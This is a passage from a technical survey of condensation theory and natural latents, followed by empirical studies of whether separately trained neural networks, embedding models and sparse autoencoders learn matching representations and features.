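Where a perfect condensation exists, this change would not make it any worse than its rivals. Its query for everything reads every notebook, a total of H(X₁, …, Xₙ), which is also the least storage that could hold all the answers. A perfect condensation minimises both storage and the amount read for every query, so no other arrangement can beat it, however heavily storage is weighted. The artificial rule matters more for data that has no perfect condensation, where one arrangement may need less storage and another less reading.

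Demski's other concern is that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, which penalising storage would not address. Suppose that a guest may ask for two large prime numbers, for their product, or for both. The primes and the product determine each other, so a notebook tagged with both questions can contain either and have the same entropy. If it contains the primes, the clerk can answer both questions with one multiplication. If it contains the product and the primes have hundreds of digits, no known method can recover the primes in a reasonable time. Condensation gives the two notebooks the same score and treats them as the same concept, although a clerk with limited time could answer both questions only from the notebook containing the primes.

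## What does the condensation theorem prove, and for which data?

Eisenstat's objectivity theorem concerns two people who organise the same data separately and agree on how probable each outcome is. If both score well enough, the latent variables of each approximately determine those of the other. For perfect condensations, they determine each other exactly. The exact result uses the latent variables at or above a scope A, meaning those whose own scopes contain every given variable in A. In the example of three words and a topic, only the topic is at or above {1, 2}, but both the topic and the choice of the first word are at or above {1}.

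Let Y and Z be perfect condensations of the same given variables, and write Y_⊇A for all of Y's latent variables at or above A. Then, for every A,

H(Y_⊇A | Z_⊇A) = H(Z_⊇A | Y_⊇A) = 0.

The proof begins with queries about single variables. The latent variables of Y whose scope includes X₁ determine X₁, as every latent variable model requires. A perfect score on the query for X₁ means that their joint entropy is no larger than the entropy of X₁, so X₁ also determines them. The same is true of every other given variable, and of Z.

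When A = {1, 2, 3}, every latent variable in Y_⊇A has X₁ in its scope, so X₁ determines Y_⊇A. The latent variables of Z whose scope includes X₁ determine X₁, so they also determine Y_⊇A. The same argument works for X₂ and X₃, so there are three groups of Z's latent variables, each sufficient to recover Y_⊇A.

We still have to show that the variables common to all three groups determine Y_⊇A. A perfect score on the query for everything means that Z's latent variables depend on one another only through those of wider scope. The groups for X₁ and X₂ are therefore independent given the variables they share, which are the ones at or above {1, 2}. As with natural latents, a variable that mediates between two others determines anything we can recover from each of them separately, so Z's variables at or above {1, 2} determine Y_⊇A. Applying the same argument to these variables and the group for X₃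 shows that Z's variables at or above {1, 2, 3} determine Y_⊇A. Swapping Y and Z proves the other direction.

In the three-word example, every perfect condensation must therefore contain a variable with scope {1, 2, 3} that is equivalent to the topic. Such a condensation also can't store any further information about just the first two words, because the topic is the only variable at or above {1, 2}.

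The proof uses only n + 1 queries, one for each given variable and one for all of them together. A model that scores perfectly on these also scores perfectly on every other query. The definition of a perfect condensation includes combinations of questions that nobody would ask, but this is therefore harmless in the exact case.

Demski writes in *Condensation* that two people who condense the data well will be able to translate between their conceptual schemes. But the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, not that anyone can compute it in practice. Similarly, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but finding them from the product can be infeasible.

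### Agreement at or above a scope

Kirchner calls the agreement "cumulative" in *elementary condensation* (2026). A latent variable with nothing above it must have an exact counterpart in the other model, but a narrower one has to match only in combination with the wider ones above it. This leaves more freedom than it may seem to.

Suppose that a sentence is about animals or tools with equal probability, and that its subject is equally likely to be singular or plural for either topic. Each word reveals the topic, and the subject and verb also reveal the grammatical number. One model stores the topic with the whole sentence as its scope, and the number with the subject and verb as its scope. Another stores the same topic, but replaces the number with a variable that is 1 for plural sentences about animals and singular sentences about tools, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who knows the topic can convert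 one variable into the other, and both variables have an entropy of 1 bit given the topic, so both models can be perfect condensations. But the number and the variable that replaces it are statistically independent.

The simple score doesn't help either, because each variable also has an entropy of 1 bit on its own. Most people would say that "plural" is a single concept that applies to both dogs and hammers, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer it to the odd alternative. Similarly, Wentworth and Lorell asked why a red marker and a red car share the property of redness.

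Other differences matter less. In the example of 36 points, one model may store a cluster's position relative to the centre of its group, and another may store its position on the page. These are equivalent given the group's position. A model can also contain a second copy of the topic with scope {1, 2}, because the second copy has no entropy given the first and so adds nothing to the conditioned score. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how many latent variables a perfect condensation has.

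The theorem also cannot separate latent variables that share a scope, because Eisenstat's definition allows only one variable per scope. If a text's cheerfulness and formality both affect every word, they form a single variable with two components. Any invertible function of that pair is as good as the original, so the rotation problem still applies to these two concepts.

Where scopes differ, condensation can rule out rotations that comparing predictions can't. For example, if the latent variables behind the pupil's test scores are verbal and numerical ability, recorded to some fixed precision, answering a query about the vocabulary test requires reading only verbal ability and the noise in that test. If they are "general ability" and "a leaning towards numbers" instead, both factors affect all four tests, so answering the same query requires reading both. The two models predict the scores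 equally well, but the first requires less reading to answer questions about one subject.

### Natural latents as a special case

Any exact natural latent Λ for X₁, …, Xₙ gives a perfect condensation. We let Λ be the latent variable with the widest scope, store each Xᵢ again in a variable of its own, and leave all other scopes empty. The conditioned score of a query B is then

H(Λ) + Σ H(Xᵢ|Λ) = H(Λ) + H(X_B|Λ) = H(X_B),

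where the sum runs over the given variables in B. The first equality holds because Λ mediates, so the entropies of the separate variables add up once we know it. The second holds because we can recover Λ from any one variable in the query, so Λ adds no entropy to the answer. If Λ is only approximately natural, the score exceeds H(X_B) by at most the sum of its mediation and redundancy errors.

Two agents with natural latents for the same given variables thus have two perfect condensations. The objectivity theorem, applied to the widest scope, implies that each natural latent determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell proved this agreement in *Natural Latents*.

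The condensation theorem is also fragile in the way natural latents are, because it assumes that both people have the same distribution over the given variables. In the example of the million-bit message, Alice's model is almost a perfect condensation under her predictions, and so is Bob's under his, but the two models differ by a million bits.

Conversely, a perfect condensation contains many natural latents. For any two given variables Xᵢ and Xⱼ, we can recover the latent variables whose scopes include both from either one, and Xᵢ and Xⱼ are independent given those latent variables. In the sentence about animals or tools, the natural latent for the subject and verb is the topic and number together, while for the subject and object it is the topic alone. With three or more given variables, we can collect every latent variable that bears on at least two of them. This collection always makes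 them independent, and we can recover it even if we leave out any one of them. We can recover it from any single variable only if no smaller group of them shares anything beyond what they all share.

### Data that have no perfect condensation

Perfect condensation requires each pair of given variables to have an exact natural latent, so it fails as easily as exact natural latents do. Two records of a coin toss have no perfect condensation if the second is wrong one time in a hundred. Variables that are each a single flip of a coin with unknown bias have none either, because one flip doesn't reveal the bias.

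Ambiguous words have the same effect. Suppose each word of a text is "cat" or "bat" if the topic is animals, and "ball" or "bat" if it is sport, with all choices equally likely. A single word has an entropy of 1.5 bits, but answering a query about one word using the model with a topic requires reading 2 bits, 1 for the topic and 1 for the choice. The extra half bit is the average uncertainty about the topic after seeing one word, since half of all words are "bat", which fits both topics. Storing each word separately is perfect for single words but repeats the information they share, which is 0.25 bits for two words and about half a bit more for each extra word in a long text. No other model is perfect either, because any variable that could be determined from either of two words alone would have to take the same value for "cat", "bat" and "ball".

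Noiseless data do not always have a perfect condensation. For example, suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end and is on exactly when the switches are in different positions. The switches are set independently, and each is equally likely to be in either position. The two switch positions and the lamp's state then each have an entropy of 1 bit. Any two of these variables are independent, but together they determine the third.

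The first switch is variable 1, the second is variable 2 and the lamp is variable 3. A perfect condensation could not store anything with a scope of two or more variables here, because we would have to be able to read that information from each of two variables that share none. The condensation would have to store each variable separately, but then a query about all three would read 3 bits when 2 are enough. The table compares this arrangement with two others.

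| Query | Entropy of the answer | Each stored separately | First switch at {1, 3}, second switch at {2, 3} | One variable for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either switch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The lamp | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Any two | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The arrangement with a latent variable for each switch uses more bits than necessary only on queries about the lamp alone. It also fits our idea that the switches control the lamp. But we could also store the second switch and the lamp, and compute the first switch from them. That model uses more bits than necessary only on queries about the first switch alone. The first model has the first switch at {1, 3} and the second has the lamp. These are independent, so the two models have nothing in common there. Which model scores better on average depends on how often people ask about the lamp or the first switch by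 itself, not on which causes which.

A quick test detects some such cases. In a perfect condensation, the latent variables whose scopes lie inside a set B are exactly those we don't read when we ask about everything outside B. Their total size, counting each given those above it, must therefore equal the entropy of X_B given all the other observed variables. For three words and a topic, each single-word scope gets 1 bit. Any two words have 2 bits of entropy given the third, which leaves nothing for their pair. All three have 4 bits, which leaves 4 − 3 = 1 bit for the widest scope, the size of the topic. For the lamp, each single scope gets 0 bits and each pair gets 1. The total is only 2 bits, so the widest scope would need 2 − 3 = −1 bit. Entropy can't be negative, so no perfect condensation exists. Data can pass the test without having a perfect condensation, as the two noisy records of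 a coin toss do.

### Agreement between imperfect condensations

Eisenstat's general theorem, which he numbers 6.8 (Kirchner cites the approximate version as 5.8), covers models whose scores are not perfect. The merging argument still works, but each step now contributes an error. We choose several queries B₁, …, B_m, and let Z* be the latent variables of Z whose scopes overlap all of them. For any latent variable V of Y, the argument gives a bound of this form:

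H(V|Z*) ≤ Σ H(V|X_Bₖ) + D.

The sum includes a reconstruction error for each query, which is how much of V remains unknown after we see the answer to that query. D measures how much Z's latent variables depend on each other beyond what wider ones explain. It is the sum, over all the merges, of the information that two groups of latent variables still share once we know the variables common to both.

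For example, take a text of 100 words drawn as above from "cat", "bat" and "ball". Let Y be the model with a topic and V the topic. Ten words leave the topic uncertain only if all ten are "bat", which happens in about one text in a thousand, so the reconstruction error is about 0.001 bits. If we divide the text into ten blocks of ten words and use each block as a query, the errors add up to about 0.01 bits. If D is small, the latent variables of Z that bear on at least one word in every block together almost determine the topic.

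The choice of queries involves a trade-off. With two blocks of 50 words, the reconstruction errors are negligible. But the conclusion is weaker, because a latent variable of Z that bears only on words 50 and 51 would count as one of the variables in Z*. With 100 blocks of one word, only variables that bear on the whole text would count, but the errors add up to 50 bits, far more than the topic's single bit.

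The bound is useless for badly organised models, as it should be. If Z stores each word separately, no latent variable overlaps two blocks, so Z* is empty and cannot determine the topic. D is then about 1 bit, the information that any two blocks share. If Z puts the whole text into one variable, that variable determines the topic, but the theorem does not give agreement in the other direction. Ten words leave about 90 bits of the text unknown, which is the reconstruction error for Z's only variable.

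We can also express the bound in terms of the scores. If neither model ever reads more than δ bits above the entropy of the answer, each reconstruction error and each term in D is at most δ. With m queries there are m reconstruction errors and m − 1 merges, so the total is at most (2m − 1)δ. For δ = 0.01, this is 0.19 bits for ten blocks but almost 2 bits for 100 single words. A small error on every query therefore does not guarantee agreement about a concept of wide scope unless a few large queries can replace many small ones.

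Kirchner warns that the theorem is about "amalgamations" and is more hedged than a short summary suggests. An amalgamation is a joint distribution that contains the latent variables of both models. Two models that share only their given variables don't come with one, and there are many ways to combine them when the given variables don't fully determine the latent variables. The bound above holds for every amalgamation, because the reconstruction errors depend only on Y and the terms in D depend only on Z.

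### Almost perfect condensation

The general theorem applies to any two models, but its bound is often too large to be informative. Eisenstat has since proposed conditions, which he calls almost perfect condensation, that keep the errors small. First, the model must have few latent variables, because excluding each one that does not belong may require a separate merge. Second, any query that includes enough of the given variables in a latent variable's scope must almost determine that latent variable. Third, almost all dependence between latent variables must be through those of wider scope, so that the terms in D are small.

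The second condition relaxes the requirement that made perfect condensation so rare, so a coin's bias can now be a latent variable if enough flips reveal it. But the argument can no longer separate two latent variables with nearly the same scope, because excluding one from the account of the other requires a query that avoids the first and still reveals the second. Eisenstat calls a model well-separated if, roughly, for any two of its latent variables, the scope of at least one includes many given variables that the other's does not. Scopes that contain a single given variable are exempt.

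According to Eisenstat, if two almost perfect condensations are both well-separated, their latent variables match one to one, and matched variables nearly determine each other in the sense of the objectivity theorem. If only one condensation is well-separated, the other's latent variables fall into groups, one for each latent variable of the first. If neither is well-separated, each latent variable in one is still determined by a small set of those in the other.

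His main example uses dice. Each die comes from a bag of differently biased ones, and each given variable is the sum of the rolls of a few dice. For example, suppose we draw 20 dice from a bag in which half the dice are fair and the other half show a six half the time. We throw every pair ten times and record only the sum of each throw, which gives 1,900 given variables. The latent variables are the 20 biases and, for each sum, a variable that records how that throw came out.

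A single sum provides less than 0.04 bits of information about either die's bias. But each die contributes to 190 sums and shares only ten of them with any given other die. If we leave out those ten, the average of the remaining 180 is enough to guess whether the die is loaded and be right about 99% of the time. Less than 0.1 bits of uncertainty remain about each die's bias. The scopes are also well separated, since each die contributes to 180 sums that any given other die does not. If Eisenstat's claim is right, anyone who organises these sums in an almost perfect and well-separated way should end up with 20 variables that correspond to the dice, without ever seeing a die on its own.

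If two of the dice were always thrown together, they would have the same scope, and only the pair of biases would be determined. Eisenstat's conditions therefore exclude sets in which two dice contribute to nearly the same sums, and also require that not too many dice contribute to each sum.

Almost perfect condensations can have poor scores. Answering a query about one sum in this example requires reading two biases and the outcome of the throw, about 5.2 bits, but the entropy of the sum is only 3.3 bits, so separate storage would be better for that query. Eisenstat acknowledges that the new conditions have no clear relation to compression, and he would like to unify the two perspectives. For now, the argument from efficient retrieval motivates the score, but the strongest claims of agreement rest on different conditions.

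Eisenstat's 2025 paper proves both the exact theorem and the general bound. He writes that theorems like the one-to-one match can also be proved, but so far he has given a definition and an informal argument, without a precise statement or a proof. He describes some choices in the definition as arbitrary and the dice example as artificial. The informal argument follows the general bound closely, so a theorem of this kind seems likely to hold, but it is less clear how much interesting data would satisfy its conditions.

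### Scenes and random walks

The difficulty shows up in a picture of a tree, where the given variables are the colours at different points. One latent variable describes the approximate shape of the whole tree, and another, with a smaller scope, describes a particular branch. To separate them, we need to recover the shape of the tree from points outside the branch. This works for a twig, which covers so few points that we can ignore them. But if the branch makes up a third of the tree, we can't know the tree's overall shape without looking at the branch. Eisenstat calls these medium-scale effects. They are a problem for his conditions because his conditions use the same number for both how many points it takes to recover a latent variable and how far apart the scopes must be.

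Counting points is also a crude measure of how much we have seen. We learn less about a tree from a hundred points on one leaf than from a hundred points scattered over it. Eisenstat suggests replacing the count with a relation that holds when a query covers a scope well enough, for example when every point in the scope is within a certain distance of a point in the query. The general bound works the same way for such a relation. But somebody has to choose the relation, and he points out that the result would be more satisfying if that choice were itself approximately unique. He also sees reasons to doubt that the colours in a natural scene have an almost perfect condensation even with this kind of relation.

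The failure of one-to-one matching is easier to calculate for random walks, where each model stores the positions at its own cut points. A random walk's future depends on its past only through its present position, so every choice of cut points satisfies the independence condition exactly, and the condition gives no reason to prefer one choice over another.

Suppose the walk starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step, and that one model's first cut is at step 480 and another's is at step 500. The position at step 480 has about 5.5 bits of entropy. Knowing the position at step 500 leaves about 3.2 bits, so the two first cuts are related but far from equivalent. If the second model also has a cut at step 475, knowing the positions at steps 475 and 500 leaves about 2 bits, and cuts closer to step 480 leave less. So each variable in the first model is approximately determined by a few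 in the second, most of them with smaller scopes, and the quality of the approximation depends on how fine a scale we use.

Eisenstat asks whether this is the best result available for random walks and whether it extends to the Ising model of magnets. In that model, each atom on a grid points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. Near a critical temperature, large regions of aligned atoms contain smaller regions pointing the opposite way, which contain still smaller ones. Physicists describe such systems with averages over blocks of atoms, and different choices of blocks give different variables. No version of the theorem yet relates these variables to each other. Such a version would cover a case where scientists already use latent variables of many scopes.

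### From random variables to strings

All these results assume a probability distribution over the given variables. Often we have only one set of data, such as a single encyclopaedia, and no agreed distribution that it came from. The algorithmic version of condensation therefore replaces random variables with strings and entropy with Kolmogorov complexity. "Y determines V" then means that a short program can compute V from Y.

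Much of the proof carries over to Kolmogorov complexity. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) cites a result that every linear inequality between entropies also holds for Kolmogorov complexity, up to terms that grow with the logarithm of the strings' lengths. The bound on H(V|Z*) is such an inequality. For strings of a million bits, the logarithm is about 20, so an argument with ten merges could add a few hundred bits to the error. That would hardly matter for a concept that takes 10,000 bits to describe, but it would far exceed the one bit that a concept like "plural" takes in each sentence.

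Defining a latent variable model for strings takes more care. In Gillen's version, a program reads the latent strings and prints the data and a list of which latent string bears on which part. If some of the narrower strings are missing, the program must still correctly print every part of the data for which it has all the relevant strings. Its list may overstate the scopes of the missing strings but must not understate them. A reader with only some of the strings can then tell which parts of the output to trust. The simpler scheme in *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* has a related rule that removing a string the program does not retrieve must not change the program's behaviour.

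Gillen wrote out the argument for two cases, each with a few latent strings. In both, he looks for patches of the data outside the scope of each unwanted string that still reveal the string he wants. He then merges the corresponding groups one at a time. The second case is harder because his version of the reconstruction condition allows the use of strings of wider scope. Recovering a narrow string therefore requires recovering the wider ones first, and the errors from both add up. He did not extend the proof to arbitrary models.

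Gillen also doubts that the conditions are sufficient for the one-to-one match that Eisenstat claims. He suspects that an extra axiom may be necessary, perhaps one requiring that every latent string be needed, or that the data contain no independences beyond those the model implies. The spare copy of the topic shows why an axiom like the first would help. In the version with entropies, a perfect condensation can include such a copy without affecting its score, and a model without the copy has no spare latent to match it. Well-separated scopes would not rule out the copy if its scope were, say, half of the text. Gillen says he is fairly sure that the result will hold in some form, but he has not worked through a full proof.

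A commenter on Gillen's proof proposed defining the complexity of x given y as K(x, y) − K(y) to avoid a logarithmic error at every merge. The rules for adding and subtracting entropies then hold exactly, and the logarithmic error appears only once, when we translate the final result back into program lengths. Gillen liked avoiding the repeated errors but was reluctant to give up the usual definition, in which each intermediate quantity is the length of an actual program.

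## Do separately trained models and feature-finding methods agree in practice?

The theorems on natural latents and condensation depend on conditions that are hard to check in a large neural network. But researchers can measure agreement directly by giving several networks matching inputs and comparing their activations. How much agreement they find depends on whether they compare whole representations or individual features.

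### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. Under this hypothesis, images and sentences are like different shadows of the same events, and good image models and good language models come to represent those events in similar ways.

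The main test gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each image, Huh and colleagues found the ten nearest neighbours among the other images, and for its caption, the ten nearest among the other captions. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours the two lists have in common. Identical arrangements score 1, and unrelated ones score 10/1023, or about 0.01.

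Language models that predicted text better had higher similarity scores with vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks also resembled each other more. But the scores between language and vision models reached only 0.16, which means they shared fewer than two in ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

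Their theoretical argument concerns an idealised contrastive learner, a model trained to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. At its optimum, the dot product of the vectors for two observations a and b is

log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] + a constant,

where p(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If every event produces exactly one image and exactly one caption, two images occur together exactly as often as their captions do. The image model and the text model then have the same dot products up to a constant, so only a rigid motion separates their vectors. Real observations are not one-to-one. A caption omits most of what a photograph shows, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example that Huh and colleagues discuss themselves.

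*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a theorem of the same kind for models trained on pairs that relate the same states of the world. If two modalities depict the same world, their solutions match up to a rotation. Next-word prediction doesn't use such pairs, which may be why language models align only partly with vision models. In the experiments, a text encoder with 109 million parameters aligned better than language models 660 times its size.

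Linear identifiability does not explain the cross-modal scores, because it applies to models that make the same predictions from the same inputs, and image and text models take different inputs.

### Correcting the measurements

Similarity scores can rise even when the representations have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two causes, width and depth, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Width affects centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure that compares two models' full tables of similarities between inputs. For unrelated representations, the CKA score grows with the ratio of activations to inputs, which reached 8 in the original comparison. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 32-layer networks allow 1,024 comparisons, and the highest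 of 1,024 chance scores tends to exceed the highest of 100. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so they can seem to converge when they don't.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, then repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times and set a threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffles score above. The corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if the original score s is below τ. For example, if τ is 0.20, a score of 0.30 becomes 0.125.

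They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation with its mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

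*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that "local" is the wrong word for the convergence, and that the important contrast is between relations and distances. For each model, they connect all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then count the links that two models' trees share. This measure covers the whole data set but ignores the lengths of the links. It also rises with capability after correction, so the convergence is not confined to close neighbours.

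When You and colleagues also required the lengths to match, the scores fell and the trend flattened. Their strictest setting removes about two thirds of the credit for a link if its lengths differ by 0.01%. Almost any two networks would score near zero on that setting, which makes a trend hard to see. The more tolerant settings are better evidence that distances converge less than relations do.

### Broad categories or fine detail?

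With 1,024 inputs, the ten nearest neighbours make up 1% of the collection, and some of them may not be very similar to the input. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million images and captions. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same modality kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so a large collection does not by itself push the score close to zero. When the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection, the cross-modal score stayed roughly constant.

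Koepke and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car. In a large collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Both matches are sensible. In a small collection, both models might have chosen the only other car. Gröger and colleagues also measured fairly coarse agreement, because the neighbourhoods they called local contained about 1% of the data.

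Further tests on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, compared the full rankings of distances between inputs. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% as high as agreement between vision models. Longer captions helped only up to 100–250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. But within a single class the figure was 77–85%, about as high as for the distances between class averages. These results don't fit neatly with the idea that the models agree about categories and disagree within them, an idea supported mainly by the nearest-neighbour test.

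Researchers also dispute whether better language models still become more similar to vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia data and found that recent ones no longer follow this trend when ability is measured by knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this partly to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between knowledge-test scores and alignment with vision models was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions but 0.66 with detailed human-written descriptions. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality matters more than length. Scores on mathematical problems did not correlate significantly with alignment.

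Herbst and colleagues found cross-modal scores slightly above 0.3 on the better captions, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. About 100 dimensions were enough to reproduce the agreement, although the language models have 1,536 to 5,120. The best match never involved the final layers, so whatever causes the agreement must also act on the middle of the network. They used 1,024 inputs and ten neighbours, so their result leaves open whether the models agree on fine detail.

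### Translating embeddings without pairs

A text embedding is a vector that a model assigns to a whole passage, so that passages with similar meanings have nearby vectors. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated embeddings from one model to another. They trained each translator on two sets of a million passages, one embedded by each model, with no passage in both sets.

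The translator maps both models' embeddings into a shared space, and from there into either model's own space. A second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, while the translator is trained to make them indistinguishable. A translator could achieve this while giving every passage the vector of some other passage, so the loss also penalizes it if translating a vector there and back changes the vector, or if translation changes the dot products between vectors.

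To score the translations, Jha and colleagues checked how often a translated vector was closer to the target model's embedding of the same passage than to its embeddings of 8,191 other passages. The table shows four of the 20 translation directions they tested. The first three columns of numbers are for questions and Wikipedia passages like those used in training.

| Translation | Cosine similarity to the correct vector | Correct match | Correct match without translating | Correct match on medical records |
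|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTE | 0.87 | 95% | 0% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 0.83 | 84% | 0% | 1% |
| Stella to GTR | 0.82 | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Stella to GTE | 0.92 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In 14 of the 20 directions, the original vectors were useless for matching, while the translated ones found the right passage at least 82% of the time. The remaining six directions needed no translation, since the models involved (GTE, Stella and E5) already placed passages in similar positions. Cosine similarity alone is a poor measure of a translation's quality, since a simpler method reached 0.85 from Granite to GTE but matched no passages correctly. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best attempt.

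The success implies that the two models' embeddings form clouds with a distinctive shape that is largely the same in both. If the embeddings formed a standard Gaussian cloud, like the factors in factor analysis, every rotation would leave the cloud unchanged, and no method could find the right rotation without paired embeddings. The results on medical records suggest that the learned translation works best for texts like those used to fit it.

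### Similar geometry and individual concepts

Even a perfect similarity score would not show that two models have the same individual concepts. Rotating a representation preserves the distances and dot products between its points, so CKA and the nearest-neighbour score don't change. The network with one coordinate for cheerfulness and another for formality would score 1 against the network that stores their sum and difference, even though none of their coordinates match.

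These measures can also miss a concept. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between vision and language peaked at 0.75 when they kept only the three directions with the most variation, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. A concept that matters in one sentence out of a thousand contributes very little to the total variation, so one model could lack it without much effect on a global score.

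Methods that look for individual features need an extra assumption to choose among rotations. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) contrasts alignment methods, which usually assume that representations differ by a simple map such as a rotation and a change of scale, with dictionary learning, which assumes that the underlying features are sparse (only a few are active for any one input).

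### How a sparse autoencoder works

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for more meaningful directions by writing each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ.

The vectors d₁ to dₘ are the dictionary, with one direction for each feature, and b is a fixed offset. The number aᵢ measures how strongly feature i is active, and is zero for nearly all features on any given input. A layer with 768 activations might have a dictionary of 32,768 features. For a legal question in French, the SAE might use a "French" direction, a "question" direction and a "legal text" direction, each with its own strength.

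An encoder computes the strengths by multiplying x by a matrix. A ReLU SAE then sets the negative results to zero, and its training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest strengths, so it needs no penalty. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

Sparsity can rule out rotations. Suppose that every text in a small collection is either cheerful or formal, never both. If we plot the texts by these two features, they lie along the two axes. These axes describe each text with one active feature, while axes rotated by 45 degrees need two.

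The same idea works for larger dictionaries. Suppose each activation vector combines two of the true features. Vectors that combine "French" and "question" fill a plane, and those that combine "French" and "legal text" fill another. The planes meet in a line, which is the direction for "French". If every pair of features occurs together at many different strengths, any dictionary of the same size that can reconstruct every vector from two of its features must have a feature along each true feature's line. The features are then unique up to their order, signs and lengths.

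This argument requires any four of the true features to be linearly independent, since two planes could otherwise meet in a line that is not a feature. For k features at a time, any 2k must be linearly independent. This condition also makes the strengths unique. If a vector had two different descriptions with k features each, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2k features that adds up to zero, which linear independence rules out.

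In practice, SAEs don't fully meet these conditions. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, or whether they occur in enough combinations. Activations contain variation that no sparse sum reproduces exactly. The encoder computes the strengths in a single step, which may not find the sparsest description. Training can also stop at a dictionary that small changes can't improve, even though a quite different one would be better.

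### Changing only the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights.

Since features have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose paired them one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the dictionary directions and the encoder's weights. A feature counted as shared if both procedures gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30%.

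The threshold of 0.7 is far above chance, because the closest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given direction. But it isn't especially strict. Two directions 45 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.71, so a direction halfway between "cheerful" and "formal" would count as a match for either. The exact threshold probably matters little here, because most pairs were clearly similar or clearly different.

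Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of longer words. A researcher who trained only the other SAE might never have found the citation feature. Shared features were easier to interpret on average, but an interpretable feature won't necessarily appear in another SAE.

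Earlier studies found more agreement. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, and Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work on GPT-2 that found more than 90% of features shared. That work used ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries. In Paulo and Belrose's own comparisons, ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK ones. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and more active features per input, and rose with longer training.

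How much agreement a study finds also depends on its measure. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) defines three measures: the average, over all features, of the highest cosine with any feature in the other SAE; the fraction of features whose highest cosine exceeds 0.7; and Paulo and Belrose's rule. Suppose that half of the features have a counterpart with a cosine of 0.98 and the rest reach only 0.30. The average is 0.64 and the fraction is one half. If every feature had a counterpart at 0.64, the average would be the same, but the fraction would be zero. The first two measures also allow several features to have the same partner. In Paulo and Belrose's data, requiring a one-to-one pairing made little difference, so the architecture and dictionary size probably explain more of the disagreement between studies.

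A shared seed can also create agreement. According to Paulo and Belrose, every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same seed. Another group used that collection to match features between adjacent layers, and the shared seed may have contributed to the matches.

### What the unstable features contain

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely each feature is to have a similar counterpart in a new SAE. It covers several models, layers, dictionary sizes and types of SAE. The stable features, those likely to reappear, carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface details of the text.

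The unstable features were not simply noise, however, because they lay in subspaces that reappeared even though their individual directions did not. Two SAEs might each use three features to cover the same three-dimensional region but point them in different directions. This is the rotation problem again, limited to the part of the activations where sparsity does not determine the axes. A low percentage of shared features is therefore less alarming, since the SAEs may capture much of the same information and divide it differently. It is still a problem for an interpreter who wants to name individual features.

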